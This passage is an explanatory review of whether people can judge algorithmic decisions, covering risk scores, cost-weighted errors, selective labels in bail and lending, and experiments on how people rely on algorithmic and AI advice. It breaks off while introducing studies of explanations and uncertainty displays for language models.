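# Can people judge whether algorithmic decisions are beneficial, and does accuracy matter more in some domains than in others?

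## What makes an algorithmic decision beneficial?

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer program makes, or that an official or professional makes with a program's output available. Most of these programs use an institution's records about someone to calculate a risk score, which is an estimate of how likely some event is, such as a patient having a disease, a borrower defaulting or a defendant missing a court date. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes how doctors, banks, college admissions offices and criminal courts act on estimates of risk, which increasingly come from statistical algorithms. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, add benefit fraud, child welfare and housing for homeless people to the list, and report that over 60% of the US population lives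 where courts use risk assessment tools.

When the stakes are high, a human often makes the final decision. This protects people only if someone can tell when the algorithm is doing harm, which is harder than it sounds. A correct output can lead to a bad decision, and a system that is right 95% of the time can still leave people worse off than they would be without it.

### Prediction, decision and outcome

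If a program estimates that a patient has a 40% chance of dying within a year, that estimate is a prediction. Whether the doctor then operates is a decision, and what happens to the patient is an outcome. Liu and colleagues use X for what the institution knows about the person, D for its decision, and Y for the outcome. A risk score estimates the probability of Y given X, and the data usually used to build and test one include X and Y but not D.

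The same prediction can inform quite different decisions. American courts use the same forecast of whether a defendant will miss a court date both to choose between jail and release and to assign supervised release. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot programme in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. The forecast's accuracy does not show which of these benefits a defendant. A lender can check a forecast of repayment against what the borrower later does, but *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) points out that there is no such outcome to check the decision to lend against. It is therefore odd to call a decision accurate, since it can only be better or worse at reaching some goal.

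Accurate predictions can even do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes how this could happen in a hospital. Doctors have given one group of patients poor care for years, so those patients have done badly, and a model trained on their records correctly predicts that similar patients will do badly too. Clinicians conclude from the prediction that treatment would be futile and withhold it. The patients then do badly, so anyone who checks the prediction against their records will find that it was correct.

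The people most at risk need not be the ones who would gain most from help. Let Y(0) be how a person would fare without some form of help, and Y(1) how they would fare with it. A score of baseline risk ranks people by their expected Y(0), whereas the gain from helping is the expected difference, Y(1) − Y(0). There can be good reasons to put the neediest first anyway, as Liu and colleagues grant, but that is a choice about who should get help, which better prediction will not settle. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) doubt that predicting which individual pupils will drop out adds much where inequality drives the outcome. They hold that their argument stands even if the predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists.

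An algorithm can also fail to improve decisions because the people making them don't use it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to training and employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored it.

### What counts as a correct output

An output can only be judged right or wrong against a ground truth, meaning a later or independent fact. For a mammogram, an X-ray used in breast screening, that fact is whether the woman turns out to have cancer, which can take years to emerge. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, using 39 months of follow-up.

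Ground truth is often less reliable than the term suggests. A recorded diagnosis may be wrong, and *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites high rates of such errors in standard chest X-ray datasets. A record may also be correct but measure the wrong thing. American health systems choose patients for extra care using tools that predict medical costs, because billing records include costs but not need. Such a tool could predict costs perfectly and still miss sick people whose care had cost little. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) includes the difficulty of measuring what one really cares about among the recurring flaws it finds in decision systems built around predictive accuracy.

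*Accuracy* is the share of all cases in which the algorithm's output matches the ground truth, or what turned out to be true. A *false positive* is a person the algorithm wrongly flags, such as a healthy woman called back for more tests or an honest claimant marked as a fraud. A *false negative* is a person it wrongly fails to flag, such as a woman whose cancer the screen misses. "Positive" means only that the algorithm flagged someone, which is usually bad news for that person.

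### Two algorithms and a thousand people

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 50 have the condition that two algorithms are designed to detect. Algorithm A correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 other people. Algorithm B correctly flags 25 and wrongly flags 19. A and B could be the same risk score, with a lower cut-off for flagging in A than in B. The table also includes the option of flagging nobody. The harms in its last two rows are invented for illustration and measured in arbitrary units.

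| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 95 | 19 | 0 |
| Correctly left alone | 855 | 931 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 195 | 519 | 1,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 5 | 480 | 120 | 50 |

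Algorithm B is clearly more accurate than algorithm A, but A can still do much less harm. Suppose the condition is cancer, a miss means a late diagnosis, and a false alarm means a second scan. If we count the harm of a miss as 20 and the harm of a false alarm as 1, A's 5 misses and 95 false alarms add up to 195 (5 × 20 + 95 × 1), while B's 25 misses and 19 false alarms add up to 519 (25 × 20 + 19 × 1).

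Now suppose the same two algorithms are used to detect benefit fraud, where a miss costs the agency a little money and a false alarm stops an honest family's income. If a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as 5, the total harm is 480 for A and 120 for B. A catches 20 more people than B but raises 76 more false alarms, so A is better when a miss is more than 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better below that.

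Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, a cost ratio of one to one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact relationship. If every error counts as half a point, accuracy is 1 minus twice the average number of points per person. Algorithm A makes 100 errors across 1,000 people, so its average is 0.05 and its accuracy is 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90. Anyone who ranks systems by accuracy is therefore assuming, probably without noticing, that both kinds of error are equally bad. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) discusses the alternative of recording how bad each error is in a small table, called a cost matrix, before choosing a system. This is still not the usual practice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in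 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

The problem is worse when the condition is rare. Nearly everyone assessed is then healthy, so a system's accuracy depends mostly on classifying healthy people correctly, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows. This is why flagging nobody is 95% accurate in the table, which is more accurate than algorithm A.

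The same pattern appears in real data. In the British mammography study, the AI system caught 54.1% of the cancers that came to light over the follow-up period, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the scan. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, against the radiologist's 95.2%. The reported detection rates imply that about 17 women in 1,000 had cancer, so overall accuracy works out to roughly 93.6% for the AI and 94.3% for the radiologist. The AI was slightly less accurate, but for every 1,000 women it found nearly two more cancers and raised about nine more false alarms. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the AI's reading.

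The two kinds of error may also harm different people. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the case of small loans, where a default harms the lender and turning away someone who would have repaid harms the applicant. A single total like those in the table doesn't show who is harmed. Deciding whether the harms differ in the way the medicine and welfare example assumes takes moral argument as much as measurement.

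### Better than what?

At the costs in the fraud example, B totals 120 and flagging nobody totals 50 (last column of the table). An agency that had no fraud checks before would therefore do harm by adopting B, even though B is the most accurate of the three options.

Most agencies, though, already have some way of making these decisions. If staff using their own judgement had caught 20 of the 50 frauds and wrongly stopped payments to 60 honest claimants, their weighted errors would total 30 × 1 + 60 × 5 = 330, and B would be a large improvement. The benefit of a way of deciding is therefore how much better people fare under it than under the realistic alternative, taking into account the harm done by each kind of error. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an institution would do without the algorithm. In bail hearings, that is the judge's own discretion.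 In housing, it is a list of priority categories that mixes health needs with local ties and old ideas about who deserves help. Both are prone to error and bias, so even an algorithm with serious flaws may still be an improvement.

Such comparisons take more work than measuring accuracy. *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy* (2019) described direct tests of prediction-based rules against standard care as rare in medicine, but there are now some very large ones. In Swedish breast screening, the realistic alternative to AI is double reading, in which two radiologists examine each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, AI sorted the scans, sent some to one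 radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

Here no one has to weigh one type of error against the other, because one fell and the other did not change. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The uncertainty around that difference includes zero, so on this measure the trial supports the claim that screening with AI is no worse, but not yet that it is better. Interval cancers are also a proxy for the outcomes patients care about, survival and good health.

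### Outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial. If the judge releases him, the court can later see whether he came back and whether the police arrested him again, but if the judge detains him, nobody can observe what he would have done. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Breast screening largely avoids this problem.

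Detention hides one kind of error almost completely. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) define a false positive as imposing cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to get out, on someone who would not have committed a crime if released without it. In the records, this person looks the same as someone who would have committed a crime. The mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, so a judge or an algorithm that leans towards detention will make few visible mistakes.

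The gap also distorts the data from which algorithms learn. A model trained only on cases with known outcomes learns about people whom a human had already selected, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that it therefore estimates something different from what its users want to know. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method for doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

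Comparing an algorithm with judges raises the same problem, but only where the algorithm is more lenient. The record shows how people behaved if the judges released them and the algorithm would have detained them, but there is no such record for people the judges detained and the algorithm would have released. Suppose judges detained 300 of 1,000 defendants, and the algorithm would have freed 100 of those 300. The number of those 100 who would have gone on to offend could be anything from 0 to 100. D'Amour had this problem with the small loans, where he could check the system's extra refusals against repayment data but not its extra approvals.

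Ben-Michael and colleagues partly solved this problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly assigned whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Randomization makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so each contains about the same unknown number of people who would offend if released. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges without the recommendation detain 300 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of those they release offend, while judges with it detain 280 of 1,000 and 75 of those they release offend. With the recommendation, judges detain five fewer people who would offend if released. Since they detain 20 fewer people in total, they must also detain 15 fewer who would not offend. The method measures the difference in each kind of error between the two ways of deciding, but the total number of errors under either one remains unknown.

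### Four things a person might judge

"Can people tell whether the algorithm is any good?" runs together four questions, and they call for different evidence.

- **Is this output right?** A radiologist looking at a marked scan faces this one, and so does a claimant reading a letter that accuses her of fraud. The claimant may know the answer for certain.
- **How accurate is the system overall?** Answering this takes many cases with a ground truth, more than most individuals ever see, and selective labels can put part of the answer out of reach for everybody.
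- **Does using it beat not using it?** Here one has to know how the people in charge would decide without it, how they behave with it, and what each error costs. A superb system that caseworkers ignore gains nothing.
- **Are the people affected better off?** This depends on what the decision does to them as well as on how well anyone sorted them. A court could pick exactly the right defendants for supervised release and still do them no good, since the evidence on whether supervised release works is mixed.

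People may be able to judge one aspect of an algorithm's decisions but not another. A claimant who knows that the letter accusing her is wrong does not know whether the system wrongly accuses one honest person in a thousand or one in ten. An official who knows the error rates may not be able to tell whether her letter is an error. A lender may correctly see that a new system reduces its losses but never hear from the rejected applicants who would have repaid.

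## Can people tell how accurate an algorithm is?

People who use a risk score every day might learn roughly how accurate it is, even without a full record of outcomes, and the law sometimes relies on this. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The court required the scores to come with a notice about the tool's limitations, and told judges to use their discretion with each defendant.

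Discretion is a safeguard only if people know roughly how far to trust the score. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether members of the public could work this out.

### Forty cases each

In March 2019 Green and Chen asked 1,156 people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial if a court released them, and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant read 40 short profiles, taken at random from a pool of 300 real cases, and gave a probability for each from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

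The researchers used only defendants whom judges had released and loans that a lender had granted, so they knew the outcome of every case. This avoids the selective labels problem, but it leaves out the defendants whom judges had kept in jail.

Green and Chen also built an algorithm for each task. The bail algorithm used a defendant's age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear in court. Given a random defendant who went on to break the terms of release and a random one who didn't, it rated the first as higher risk 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The bail algorithm was about as good as the tools used in American courts. The loan algorithm scored 71% on the same measure.

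Participants and algorithms earned points by the same rule:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

Green and Chen measure accuracy with a score that gives partial credit, rather than as the share of outputs that are correct. The score is 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release (or the borrower defaulted) and 0 otherwise. If a participant predicts a 30% risk, the score is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when the defendant keeps to the terms and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when he breaks them. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75. Participants earned up to five cents per case based on this score, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. A person who thinks the risk is 30% can expect an average score of 0.79 by saying so, and less with any other answer.

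They assigned each participant at random to one of six conditions. The table gives the average score in each condition and the *gain*, which is how much of the gap between the unaided score and the algorithm's score the condition closed. A gain of 0 means people scored the same as they did unaided, and 1 means they scored the same as the algorithm.

| Condition | What participants saw | Bail: score | Bail: gain | Loans: score | Loans: gain |
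|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Plain estimate | The profile and the algorithm's estimate | 0.774 | 0.464 | 0.802 | 0.682 |
| Default | The same, with the estimate already filled in as the answer | – | 0.011 to 0.603 | – | 0.327 to 0.821 |
| Explanation | The estimate and the facts that pushed it up or down | – | 0.011 to 0.603 | – | 0.327 to 0.821 |
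| Update | The profile, then the estimate and a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.603 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Feedback | The estimate, then the real outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.011 | 0.779 | 0.327 |
| Algorithm alone | | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

The gains for Default and Explanation fell between those for Feedback and Update, and neither condition's scores differed reliably from those with the plain estimate. Default imitates courts that start from the algorithm's recommendation and require judges to justify any override.

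Averaged over all conditions, participants scored 0.768 on bail and the algorithm scored 0.803. On loans, participants scored 0.793 and the algorithm scored 0.823. Most participants could see the algorithm's answers, so they could have matched its score by copying them.

These scores also show how hard the task was. Without help, people did no better on bail than someone who answers 50% every time. About 32% of the defendants in the pool broke the terms of release, so a participant who answered 30% for everyone would have scored about 0.78. The algorithm scored only about 0.02 higher.

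### Ratings that did not follow performance

After the 40 cases, Green and Chen asked participants to rate, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), how confident they were in their decisions and how accurate they thought the algorithm was. The average ratings were all just above 3. Everyone in a task saw the same algorithm but a different set of 40 cases, so the algorithm was more accurate for some participants than for others. If people can perceive accuracy, those for whom it was more accurate should have rated its accuracy higher.

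People who saw the algorithm perform better did not rate it higher in any of ten comparisons, which covered the five conditions that showed people the algorithm's estimate, across two tasks. There was no detectable relationship in seven. In the other three (Update in both tasks, and Default for loans), people who had seen the algorithm perform better rated it lower. People's confidence had no detectable relationship with their own scores in eight of the ten comparisons, and in the other two, both for loans, the more confident participants did worse.

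The negative results call for some caution. In twenty comparisons, about one would be expected to look significant by chance, and four of the five negative results were only moderately strong. The fifth, for the algorithm's accuracy in the Update condition on loans, was much stronger. The most reliable finding is that none of the comparisons showed a positive relationship.

An earlier, smaller experiment had similar results. In June 2018 Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had 554 people judge 25 defendants each, some with the algorithm's estimate and some without. The more confident participants again scored worse, and ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had performed. Ratings of its fairness were also unrelated to the gap between its false positive rates for black and white defendants. But people judged the algorithm's influence on them reasonably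 well, as those who reported that it had influenced them a lot had moved closer to its estimates.

In the 2019 experiment, Update participants made the best predictions, yet in both tasks they tended to rate the algorithm higher when it was less accurate. Even their first guesses, made before they saw the algorithm's estimate for that case, were better than predictions in the baseline condition, scoring 0.772 against 0.750 on bail and 0.799 against 0.757 on loans. Green and Chen think that seeing the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases had trained them. It seems that people can learn from an algorithm and make better predictions with it while having little idea how accurate it is.

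### How much was there to notice?

Green and Chen conclude that people could not evaluate the algorithm, and they doubt that human discretion can act as the check on risk scores that courts assume it is. I think the experiment supports a narrower claim, mostly because of its design.

Only participants in the Feedback condition learned what had happened to the defendants or the loans. The others could compare the algorithm's prediction, such as a 40% risk, with their own guess, but not with the outcome. It would therefore have been surprising if their ratings had reflected the algorithm's real performance.

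The differences in performance were also small. In the 2018 experiment, the algorithm's lowest average score over a participant's 25 cases was 0.69 and its highest was 0.91. Averages over 40 cases vary less, and by a rough calculation, about two-thirds of the participants in the 2019 bail task would have seen the algorithm score within 0.03 of its overall average. The algorithm was the same throughout, so these differences came from which cases each person happened to draw. Someone who took "How accurate is the algorithm?" to be about the algorithm in general should have given the same answer however well it scored on their own cases.

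A five-point scale makes small differences even harder to detect, because a person who notices that the algorithm did slightly better than expected may still tick 3. The scale can't be the whole explanation, since people's reports of how much the algorithm influenced them matched their behaviour. But influence varied widely, from people who ignored the estimates to people who copied every one.

Green and Chen also tested whether people relied more on the algorithm's better predictions, though similar doubts apply to this test. They measured reliance by how far an answer moved from the unaided guess towards the algorithm's estimate. If people without the algorithm put a defendant's risk at 40%, the algorithm estimates 20% and a participant answers 30%, her reliance is 0.5. People relied more on better predictions in only one of the ten comparisons (Explanation, for loans), and relied on them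 less in three of the bail conditions.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because the score for a single prediction depends heavily on luck. Suppose the algorithm gives ten similar defendants a 30% risk and three of them miss court. The estimate was exactly right, yet it scores 0.51 for those three and 0.91 for the other seven. A participant would have needed information about the seven that the algorithm lacked to rely on it more for them.

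The participants were laypeople doing an online task, and Green and Chen say that judges and loan officers might behave differently. Professionals see far more cases, but they don't usually learn the outcome straight away either, as Green and Chen acknowledge, and they never learn it for detained defendants or rejected borrowers.

So the two experiments provide little evidence about whether people could distinguish a good algorithm from a terrible one. But they give good reason to think that people don't learn how accurate an algorithm is just by using it without seeing outcomes. Many of the officials who are supposed to supervise algorithms are in that position.

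### Outcomes one at a time

The most serious of these objections does not apply to the Feedback condition, where participants (210 in the bail task and 113 in the loan task) learned the true outcome after every answer. Their ratings of the algorithm still had no detectable relationship with its performance, although the differences they had to notice were as small as those in the other conditions.

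More surprisingly, feedback made their predictions worse. On bail they scored 0.751, statistically indistinguishable from the score of people who had never seen the algorithm. Green and Chen calculate that people shown the plain estimate would have done this badly only if the algorithm had been about 2.5% worse on bail and 2.9% worse on loans.

In the bail task, 42.9% of participants gave the same answer as the algorithm on the first case. That share dropped immediately afterward, averaging 26.4% over the next 39 cases and ranging from 22.9% to 31.4%. Meanwhile, people gave extreme answers more often. Answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common on bail and 2.8 times as common on loans.

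Green and Chen attribute this to the feedback, which showed only whether the defendant had broken the terms of release. Many participants seem to have concluded that their own answers should also be either 0% or 100%. Under the scoring rule, such answers do worse on average. For a defendant whose risk really is 30%, an answer of 30% scores 0.79 on average and an answer of 0% scores 0.70. Participants may well feel that 0% was the better answer, though, because it gets a perfect score seven times out of ten.

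The explanation fits the timing and the shift to extreme answers, but Green and Chen did not test it separately, for example by giving feedback in another form. Forty separate outcomes are also an awkward way to learn about an algorithm that estimates probabilities. To rate it properly, a participant would have had to remember dozens of estimates, group similar ones, and compare each group with how often the event occurred.

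### When someone else does the counting

People respond to accuracy much more clearly when the differences are large and they are shown the overall results. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked participants to predict whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. Participants made a guess, saw the model's yes-or-no answer, and could then change their own. After 20 of the 40 cases, a screen showed them what percentage they and the model had each got right.

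In one of their experiments, with 1,042 people, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, depending on the group. Every group saw identical predictions for the last 20 cases. People who had seen the model do better on the first 20 cases switched to its answer more often and reported trusting it more. This held whether the researchers had initially described the model as 50% or 90% accurate.

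This conflicts with Green and Chen less than it seems to. The gap between 55% and 100% is far wider than anything their participants saw, and participants in the dating study didn't have to perceive it because the screen showed them the accuracy. Yin and colleagues also describe work by Yu and colleagues that comes closer to contradicting Green and Chen. In a simulated factory, users of a system for spotting faulty items weren't told its accuracy and had only feedback after each interaction. They came to perceive its accuracy correctly, and their trust settled at a matching level. They may have succeeded because it is easier to check whether an item is faulty than whether a 30% risk estimate is right.

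What people hear about a model beforehand also affects how often they follow it. In the largest of the dating experiments, 1,994 participants all saw the same predictions. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases. All of these claims were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that agreed on all 40 cases. Before the results screen, people followed the model more often if they had heard it was 90% or 95% accurate. Offering some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

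After the screen showed that the model had got 16 of 20 cases right, or 80%, the earlier claim about its accuracy had a much smaller effect. It accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. A model that gets 16 of 20 cases right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere between about 56% and 94%. Someone who had heard 90%, based on hundreds of cases, therefore had good reason not to abandon that figure, so the remaining effect was not simply a bias.

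When the model got only 55% right, participants told it was 90% accurate no longer followed it detectably more often than those told it was 60% accurate. This is also reasonable, because a 90% accurate model would almost never do so badly over 20 cases. A difference remained in the experiment where the claims were 50% and 90%. People seem to use a clear overall accuracy figure fairly sensibly, but they depend on whoever supplies it to be honest and to have tested the model on cases like theirs.

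### What else moves people's trust

Without such a total, people rely on other cues, such as the word "algorithm". In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them an advisor's estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them revise their guess. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The pattern was similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and of romantic attraction (38% against 26%). The advice was identical in each pair, so its quality can't explain the difference.

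Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, most of them specialists in judgement and decision making, who on average predicted the opposite result. Participants in a different forecasting task also preferred an algorithm when choosing whose estimate should decide their bonus, with 88% picking it over another participant and 66% picking it over themselves.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice combined the guesses of 314 people, which made it far better than any one participant's guess, but participants moved their own guesses only about a third of the way towards it. Logg and colleagues also gave the same forecasting questions to 301 laypeople and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals largely disregarded advice from any source, and when the advice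 came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. This is one reason not to assume that Green and Chen would have found better judgement among experts.

Participants in these experiments never learned how good the advice had been. The preference can reverse when people see an algorithm make mistakes, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 people the same ten loan applicants and told them the assessments came from either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". Participants saw whether each applicant had repaid. In every version, the assessor wrongly predicted that four applicants who repaid would default.

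People rated the analyst and the model about the same until the first mistake. Ratings of both then fell, but the model's fell further. By the end, people considered the model less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the analyst, and were less willing to have a bank use it. The gap in perceived accuracy was modest, about a quarter of the typical spread in people's ratings, and the gap in willingness to have a bank use it was about half of that spread.

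The Toronto researchers also varied who was wrongly assessed. Some participants saw mistakes about two men and two women (the unbiased pattern), while others saw mistakes about four women (the biased pattern). After the first mistake in the biased pattern, ratings of the model fell much further than ratings of the analyst. In the unbiased pattern, the two falls didn't differ significantly. At the end, people rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model, and two participants who had seen the biased analyst made a point of calling the assessments fair. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the 179 participants were split into four groups. But the assessor was right six times out of ten in every group, so differences in accuracy can't explain these results.

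Mok and colleagues found that people notice errors when they see the right answer. The errors were obvious, because the assessor had given people who repaid only about a 5% chance of doing so. People's conclusions about the assessor depended partly on what they thought it was.

How much weight people give an algorithm's estimate can also depend on who is being assessed. In Green and Chen's 2019 bail task, when the algorithm put the risk higher than unaided participants had, people who saw the plain estimate moved 50% of the way towards it if the defendant was black and 12% of the way if he was white. Update reduced this gap from 38 percentage points to 7, which is another reason to have people commit to a guess first.

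The 2018 experiment found a smaller gap in the same direction, 68% against 54%. Part of this gap came directly from race, and part came from prior convictions, which were more common among the black defendants. The algorithm's estimate already included a defendant's convictions, but participants who read about them in the profile counted them again.

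## Can people tell when a single decision is wrong, and do explanations help?

Someone who doesn't know how accurate an algorithm is overall may still catch some of its mistakes. For example, a caseworker who doesn't know a fraud system's error rates might see at once that it has confused two claimants with the same name.

### Accepting more is not detecting more

*Error detection* means following an algorithm more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an algorithm answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 75 of every 100 cases. A reviewer who accepts every output is also right in 75 cases but detects no errors. A second reviewer rejects one output in five at random. She keeps 60 of the 75 right outputs and corrects 5 of the 25 wrong ones, so she is right in 65 cases. Persuading her to accept every output would raise her score by ten points without making her better at spotting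 mistakes. A third reviewer does show error detection, because she accepts 90% of the right outputs but only 50% of the wrong ones. She is right in 80 cases.

The final score alone therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer catches mistakes, so researchers compare how often people follow correct outputs with how often they follow wrong ones. For the three reviewers, these rates differ by 0, 0 and 40 percentage points. Overrides provide a second check, because on yes-or-no questions a reviewer scores higher than she would by accepting every output only if more than half of her overrides are correct.

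Some researchers use signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, to express the same idea. If H is the share of right outputs a person follows and F is the share of wrong ones, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Sensitivity measures error detection, and a negative bias means that the person tends to accept advice whatever its quality. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) points out that when an AI is more accurate than the person using it, a shift towards acceptance improves the results by itself. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the same two measures to human oversight.

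People can also agree with an algorithm by coincidence, since someone who never sees its advice will often give the same answer. Many experiments therefore record a first answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on the right outputs, and 20 of them used this kind of step-by-step design.

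### Used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how an AI reached its answer. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each of 240 German-speaking adults judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the correct answers.

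The language model GPT-5.1 had assessed every listing three times: once from the photographs, once from the technical details, and once from both. All participants saw the overall verdict, which was right for exactly 75% of the listings. Half also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the details. Half of each group also read explanations.

Participants who saw only the overall verdict made the right decision in 61.8% of cases. Those who also saw the separate verdicts and the explanations did so in 66.9%, and those who saw just one of these additions did so in 63% to 64%. But the extra information mostly made people more willing to agree with the verdict. They followed right verdicts more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) and overrode wrong ones less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The gap between how often they followed right verdicts and how often they followed wrong ones barely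 changed, from 11.6 percentage points to 12.8. These rates give a sensitivity of 0.31 without the extra information and 0.38 with it, and a bias of −0.31 without it and −0.56 with it.

A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, better than the average in any of the four groups. Across all groups, participants overrode 30.5% of the verdicts, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

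When the photograph verdict and the details verdict agreed, people who could see this followed correct overall verdicts more often than people who could not (80.0% against 70.8%), but caught fewer wrong ones (25.0% against 37.5%). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that agreement did not indicate whether the overall verdict was right. Seeing the separate verdicts disagree changed almost nothing.

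The pool contained only 16 listings with a wrong verdict, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in error detection. Participants also had no new facts about the car, because the separate verdicts came from the same model and the explanations described its reasoning about photographs and details that people could already see.

### When an AI keeps giving the same answer

Errors that follow a pattern should be easier to notice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied class imbalance, a common source of such errors in which one outcome dominates the data a model learns from. They asked 46 people in Britain to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then change their own.

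Participants used two AI models for 60 cases each. One model's training data contained equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, while dengue made up about 90% of the other's. The researchers selected cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

With the balanced model, people switched to the AI's answer 55% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 42% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, so they showed some ability to detect errors. With the unbalanced model, they switched 12% and 25% of the time, respectively.

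von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the unbalanced model's bias and stopped relying on it. This explains why they kept more of their own right answers, but they rejected nearly all of the model's useful corrections too. They also came under its influence. Compared with the balanced model's advice, its advice doubled the odds that people would choose dengue rather than a cold. Over the 60 cases, even their first answers drifted towards dengue, although the researchers decided to examine this trend only after preregistration.

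This drift is an example of base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common something is. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Doctors make the same mistake with test results. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer.

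Dengue was far more common among the unbalanced model's cases than the instructions implied, so participants who trusted the instructions had good reason to reject a correct dengue diagnosis. Part of the apparent failure to use good advice may therefore be sensible reasoning from misleading information.

### Explanations, sources and uncertainty

An explanation could help people find mistakes by exposing bad reasoning, but the simple explanations in Green and Chen's experiment did not reliably improve predictions. Language models now write fluent explanations by default, and two recent experiments tested whether these and other additions help people judge the models' answers.

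*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight obscure yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, again with AI answers that were right half the time. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw how uncertain the AI was about the whole answer, about each step of its reasoning, or about each word, with uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could follow links and search the web.

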